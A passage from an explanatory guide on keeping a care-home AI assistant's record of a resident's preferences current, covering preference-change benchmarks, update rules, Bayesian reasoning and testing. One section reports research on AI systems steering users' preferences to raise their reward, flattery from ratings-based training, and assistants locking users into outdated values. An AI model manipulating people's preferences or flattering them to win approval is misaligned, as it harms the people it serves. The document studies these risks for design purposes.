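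Two newer models had similar trouble on a subset of 200 questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. They did no better when shown only the relevant conversations, scoring 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change then raised their scores to about 49% and 69%. When the models answered from notes they had taken on the relevant conversations, they scored only 21.5% and 42%, even though they had been told to record any changed preference.

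After a fall or a bereavement, a carer should ask Mrs Pryce what she wants and write her answer as a plain statement of what has changed and when. Staff should also remove the old rule from what the assistant can read, because GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong when it was given such a statement.

The scores are limited evidence about real people because the users are simulated. Language models wrote the events, the new preferences and the replies, so the correct answer is whatever a language model thought would follow from the event. Li and colleagues checked these answers with a group of three annotators, who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event. A majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions, so the changes are plausible, but real people are less predictable. In the human study, participants' ratings didn't shift enough to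 count as a change after more than four-fifths of the events. An assistant that learned to infer a new preference from every event would make a different mistake, by changing rules that Mrs Pryce still wanted.

### Weighting recent evidence

The simplest automatic update gives recent evidence more weight than old evidence. The rule from Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, which moves the model a fraction λ of the way towards each new observation, could update the ten minutes that the assistant waits after Mrs Pryce gets up at night. Suppose her trips to the bathroom start taking 16 minutes. After n nights, the estimate is

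16 − 6 × (1 − λ)^n

With λ at 0.1, the estimate reaches 13.1 minutes after seven nights and 15.4 after 22. With λ at 0.5, it reaches 15.6 after four nights, but a single unusual night also changes it more. If she dozes off in the bathroom once and takes 40 minutes, a λ of 0.5 moves the estimate from 10 minutes to 25, while a λ of 0.1 moves it to 13.

Either setting could put her in danger. If she is taking longer because she has become weaker, the assistant would wait longer just when she needs help sooner. Somebody has to decide what a longer trip means, because the average only tracks how long she takes.

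Averaging also makes no sense for many entries. If Mrs Pryce once wanted Helen to know everything about her health and now wants her to know only about emergencies, averaging the two would produce a rule she has never wanted.

Ratings raise a further problem because people use scales differently. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and learns which features a shopper cares about, such as durability or ease of use. It compares each rating with the shopper's usual rating, so if someone who normally gives high scores gives a middling one, it lowers the weight of the features that summary emphasised. But one rating covers the whole summary, so a shopper annoyed by a remark about price may also see less about durability. A carer can avoid this problem by asking Mrs Pryce what she disliked.

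### Forgetting only the part that changed

If the assistant gives less weight to everything it learned a year ago, it loses confidence in entries that are still right. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a way to forget selectively. Its system chooses one of several AI-written replies for a user and receives the user's rating of only that one. It predicts how much the user will like each reply and tracks how uncertain each prediction is.

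In standard methods of this kind, uncertainty falls as ratings accumulate and never rises. If a user who likes short, formal replies starts to want long ones, the system will be confidently wrong about length and have little reason to try a longer reply and discover its mistake. Forgetting all old ratings would fix this, but the system would have to relearn that the user likes formality.

After each rating, PEARL reduces its uncertainty about replies with similar features, as standard methods do. It then compares its latest error with the average of its recent errors for that user. If the latest error is larger, PEARL restores some uncertainty about those features, in proportion to the square of the error and never beyond the level it started with. Its confidence about unrelated features stays the same. It then chooses the reply with the highest value of

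predicted rating + γ × average recent error × uncertainty

where γ sets how readily it experiments. It therefore experiments most with users it has recently misjudged.

The average error responds quickly because each new value is 0.3 times the old average plus 0.7 times the latest error. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.1. If PEARL predicts a rating of 0.9 and the user gives 0.2, the error is 0.7 and the average rises to 0.52. One bad mood could cause the same rise, but if the next two errors are 0.1, the average falls to 0.23 and then 0.14. A false alarm about a chatbot's style therefore leads to a few unusual replies, which is acceptable, but a false alarm about a rule on falls would not be.

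Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models. They simulated change by reversing some users' ratings, so that the best reply became the worst. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten rounds.

| How the system chooses replies | Half of users reversed | Three-quarters reversed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.542 | 0.537 |
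| Never updates its predictions | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Updates, and always picks the reply it predicts is best | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Updates and experiments, but never restores uncertainty | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| PEARL | 0.641 | 0.667 |

When preferences reversed for three-quarters of users, the system that never updated did worse than chance. When they reversed for half of users, the best of the methods that discarded all old data after a fixed number of interactions scored only 0.560. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as always picking the best prediction, which scored 0.684.

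The test doesn't closely match the problem that motivates the method. Each reversed user changed completely, whereas someone who starts to want longer replies has changed in one respect. PEARL also learns from thousands of ratings from many users, which a home with forty residents won't have.

Staff can still apply the principle by hand. If Mrs Pryce's record has twenty entries and a fall casts doubt on two of them, staff can lower the confidence of those two and ask about them. Asking about all twenty again would take ten times as many questions. The difficult part is deciding which entries belong together. A fear of falling could affect how she gets up at night, how she bathes and whether she walks to the dining room, but it probably doesn't affect what Helen may be told.

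### Keeping rival explanations open

Suppose Mrs Pryce slips in the bathroom and bruises her hip, and the doctor gives her a new sleeping tablet. On five of the next seven nights, she rings for a carer before getting up. She may want company from now on, she may still prefer to get up alone but be in pain, or the tablet may be making her unsteady. If staff rewrite the rule now, they have to guess which explanation is right. They can instead keep all three and look for a question whose answer would show which is right.

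Bayes' theorem shows how far each piece of evidence should shift their view:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(evidence)

Suppose staff start by assigning a 20% chance to a lasting wish for company, 50% to pain and 30% to the tablet. The 20% is close to the 17.5% of events that changed preferences in Li and colleagues' human data. Staff judge that she would ring this often with probability 0.9 if she wanted company, and 0.6 under either of the other explanations. Multiplying the starting chance of each explanation by the matching probability gives 0.18 for company, 0.30 for pain and 0.18 for the tablet, a total of 0.66. The chance that she wants company rises from 20% to 0.18 / 0.66, or 27%.

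All three explanations predict the changed behaviour, so a week of it gives staff very little evidence about which one is right. A carer then asks, "When your hip is better and you've finished the tablets, would you want to get up by yourself again?" Mrs Pryce says no, she would want somebody with her. Assuming, as before, that 15% of her answers depart from her settled view, the probability of this answer is 0.85 if she wants company and 0.15 if she doesn't. The carer asks again a few days later and gets the same answer.

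| Explanation | Before she starts ringing | After the week | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants company from now on | 20% | 27% | 68% | 92% |
| She prefers to get up alone, but her hip hurts | 50% | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| The tablet makes her unsteady | 30% | 27% | 12% | 3% |

The starting figures are guesses, but the question would be more informative than the ringing under most reasonable guesses. The second answer counts for this much only if it is independent of the first. If she was in pain both times, it adds less, so the carer should ask again on a day when her hip is comfortable.

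Until the matter is settled, the assistant needs a temporary rule. It could offer to call someone as soon as Mrs Pryce sits up, and let her refuse. If she would rather be alone, she puts up with an unwanted question for a couple of weeks, but if the tablet is to blame, the offer may prevent another fall. The rule should have an end date, so staff have to decide whether to replace it.

When both answers are in, staff can revise the levels of the entry that have changed. Mrs Pryce still values independence and still wants to wash and dress herself. The norm for getting up at night was to leave her alone unless she needed or wanted help, and it is now to have someone with her every time. The requirement changes from a ten-minute wait to an immediate call. The new entry records her own words and both dates, and notes that it replaces the entry of 4 March. Staff also mark it for review when her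 hip has healed, because she may feel braver by then.

### When the assistant may have caused the change

The table leaves out a fourth explanation, that the assistant talked her into it. After the fall, it might have asked her every night whether she was sure she could manage, until she was no longer sure. Her answers would then be sincere and consistent, but staff would still have reason to hesitate before acting on them.

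*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. AI researchers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives each of the system's actions a score. In this paper, the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action may then score well under one state of mind and badly under another.

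In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. As he is now, Bob would score this at −100. Once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores it at +100. If the system always follows his latest preferences, n rounds of conspiracy theories score

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

Leaving Bob alone scores zero. Over three or more rounds, the system scores higher by changing him, even though he objects at the start. It can do this without intending any harm, because his preferences are one of the things it can alter to raise its score.

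Following Bob's first preferences has the opposite danger. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he wants, its best strategy is to keep him believing in them, and to persuade him again if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will say each time that he wants things to stay as they are. A home that regularly reassesses its residents could have the same problem if the assistant has influenced their answers.

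Following someone's original preferences can also make them unhappy. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and all of them had flaws.

| What the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
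|---|---|
| Approval at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Approval by their final preferences | Rewards any influence they end up approving of |
| Approval by their first preferences | Can freeze people, or make them unhappy later |
| Approval by the preferences they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
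| Approval at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Approval of the next action only | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Approval by one set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Results that every version of the person prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

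How far this applies to the care-home assistant depends on what its supplier trains it to do. An assistant trained only to follow written rules isn't rewarded when Mrs Pryce comes to agree with one of them. But if the supplier trains the next version on residents' ratings, that training may reward replies that win residents over. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second row of the table, which would help explain why chatbots flatter people.

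Later work has extended the idea more than it has tested it on people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system changes the values by which people will judge it. The paper argues that this could happen to whole societies, as years of living with AI systems might make people more willing to let the systems act on their own, but it doesn't measure how often such shifts happen.

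*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) offers a way to look for the assistant's influence. It contains 2,400 series of conversations in which a simulated user's views may change, and annotators recorded any new facts the user had learned in each conversation. These records distinguish users who change their minds because of evidence from those the model has nudged, which *HorizonBench* doesn't attempt. The paper tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The models that adapted most readily to the user were poor at resisting unfounded drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes.

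Staff could do something similar for Mrs Pryce. With her permission, a carer could look back over the two weeks before she changed her mind and read what the assistant said to her about getting up. If it raised the subject every night and she had learned nothing new, a carer could take over the night-time offers for a week while the assistant stays silent, then ask her again. This would only roughly show what she would have wanted without the assistant, but the home can't observe that directly.

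### How outdated values can lock in

In Carroll and colleagues' model, the problem arises because the system pursues a person's approval. Tomašev and colleagues simulate assistants that have no goal but can still hold people back from changing by reflecting their old values to them.

At each step, each of the 1,000 simulated users moves 5% of the way towards the values that would best suit their circumstances, and their assistant pulls them towards its stored model of their values. The strength of this pull is called "alignment strength" in the paper, though it could equally be called influence. It stays the same whatever happens.

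The researchers then changed the circumstances suddenly. Users whose assistants had a strength of 0.1 became badly suited to the new circumstances but recovered quickly. At a strength of 0.5, users remained badly suited to them for the rest of the 150-step run. They also kept using their assistants, because users in the simulation give up an assistant only when its model differs from their own values. Here the user and the assistant still agreed, though both were out of date. In a variation, the assistant's flattery hid differences between them, so users were slower to stop using it.

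In the paper's equations for a single user, the user's values eventually catch up with new circumstances, but the time this takes depends on the assistant's influence and the update rate. With no influence, half the gap between the user's values and the new circumstances closes in about 14 steps. At the default update rate of 0.1, this takes 25 steps when the influence has a strength of 0.1 and 80 steps when it has a strength of 0.5. Raising the update rate to 0.5 cuts the 80 steps to about 27.

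The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated assistant can only pull people towards their own past, so stronger influence is bound to slow their adaptation. A real assistant could also help Mrs Pryce adapt by telling her about a walking frame or a new exercise class. The simulation also assumes that one set of values suits each person's circumstances best, and that everyone is equally open to influence. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but gives no estimate of how often it does.

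Together, the two models suggest treating updates to the record and the training of the assistant as separate decisions. A home can update Mrs Pryce's record promptly when she changes her mind, so that her earlier views have less influence. It can also ask the supplier not to train the assistant on how readily she agrees with it, so that the assistant is not rewarded for changing her mind.

### Who makes the revision

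The assistant could revise the record automatically from what it observes. This takes none of Mrs Pryce's time and suits low-stakes, reversible choices such as morning music. If the assistant gets it wrong, she can ask for a different song. But she may never learn that an automatic revision has changed what Helen hears about her, in which case she can't object to it.

A second policy is to revise the record with the person. *Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) proposes a repeating cycle in which software compares what a user does with the values the user has stated, points out any mismatch, suggests alternatives and invites the user to reflect. The researchers built a shopping app to illustrate this. A user might define sustainable food as food that has travelled no more than 1,500 miles. If the user then buys something from further away, the app shows the conflict and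 suggests other products. The user can ignore it, buy something else, or decide that 1,500 miles was the wrong limit.

The option to change the limit makes the cycle useful for keeping a record current, because a mismatch may mean that the stated value is out of date. In the care home, though, the assistant would have to word its suggestion carefully. If it told Mrs Pryce that ringing for help conflicts with her independence, it would be pressing her to live up to what she said in March. A carer could instead say, "You've been ringing at night lately. Shall we change what happens when you get up?" The shopping app is a proof of concept, so it doesn't show whether people welcome such prompts or tire of them.

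People may also respond to a mismatch in ways the software isn't designed to handle. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) held a workshop for researchers who use language models as research assistants. Participants kept diaries of times when the model didn't fit their values. They mostly described unexpected replies and breakdowns in the task or the social interaction, and seldom saw these as ethical violations. Some wanted to adjust the model or interpret its behaviour, while others deliberately stopped engaging with it.

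If Mrs Pryce stops talking to the assistant in the evenings, she may be correcting it, but a system that learns only from conversations would not record that. A carer could keep a short diary for residents who can't keep their own, noting remarks such as "it was being bossy again" without first deciding which value they concern. Researchers at work are very different from care-home residents, but participants in the COPD workshops also found it easier to give examples than to name values.

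A third policy keeps some values fixed and revises only how the assistant applies them. McKinlay and colleagues contrast this with a system whose only value is to satisfy its stakeholders, which they call "flexible but unpredictable". They think it safer for designers to build in clearly defined values and methods for working out what those values require in each situation. People can then predict what the system will do and audit it afterwards. For example, an inspector could check the assistant's messages against a rule that it shares health information only as the resident has agreed, with stated exceptions for care. It would be much harder to check whether the assistant had kept residents satisfied by acceptable means.

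This is a design argument, and McKinlay and colleagues did not test the two kinds of system against each other. The main objection is Spizzirri's example of consent, in which the assistant follows a fixed rule that no longer protects the user. "Fixed" should therefore mean that staff and residents can revise the rule, but the assistant can't revise it by itself.

The fixed rules should also be about how the assistant behaves towards everyone, such as reporting falls to the nurse and not pressing residents to change their minds. What Mrs Pryce values should stay open to revision, or the home would again have the problem of following someone's first preferences. Within those limits, the assistant can adjust her music by itself, and she and a carer can together revise anything that affects her safety or her relationship with Helen.

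### Checking that the revision worked

A new entry in the record doesn't prove that the assistant will follow it. Li and colleagues describe another test, *STALE*, that measures three abilities: recognising that an old fact no longer holds, resisting a question that assumes it does, and acting on the new fact. Staff can adapt this test by first asking the assistant how Mrs Pryce likes to get up at night. They can then send a test message saying that there is no need to call anyone because she likes to be left alone. Finally, they can trigger the bed sensor and see whether a carer gets a call.

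One successful test isn't enough, because a language model may answer the same question differently next time. Even if it passes 20 out of 20 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tests without an error. For a rule that protects someone from a fall, it is safer to have ordinary software call the carer whenever the sensor detects movement, and to use the language model only for the conversation.

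Staff should also test a few entries they didn't mean to change. If the assistant now offers Mrs Pryce help with dressing, it has applied the revision too widely. They should also go through the home's list of places where entries end up, in case a copy of the old rule is still in use.

Staff can then check whether the new rule fits Mrs Pryce by writing down, before it takes effect, what they expect to see if it does. Suppose that, once her hip has healed, she would accept company on 90% of nights if she wanted it, and on 60% if she would rather be alone but didn't like to refuse. The probability that she accepts on at least nine nights out of ten would be 74% in the first case and 5% in the second. If she accepts on only six, a carer should ask her again.

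A carer should also ask her openly how the nights have been, since she may accept the new rule only because she has given up arguing. She may make fewer corrections for the same reason, but if she still chats to the assistant about other things and tells the carer that the nights are better, the rule probably suits her. Staff should restart the running count of corrections once they know what is normal under the new rule.

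The revision may also affect other people on the stakeholder register. A carer who visits the room twice a night may wake the neighbour or have less time for someone down the corridor. If so, staff may need to change how the carer enters or how many people work at night, while keeping the rule Mrs Pryce asked for.

Staff should keep the previous rule where they can restore it quickly, and plan the next check sooner than usual. The new entry is based on only two answers, both from the weeks after a fall, and Mrs Pryce may feel differently once she has slept well for a month.
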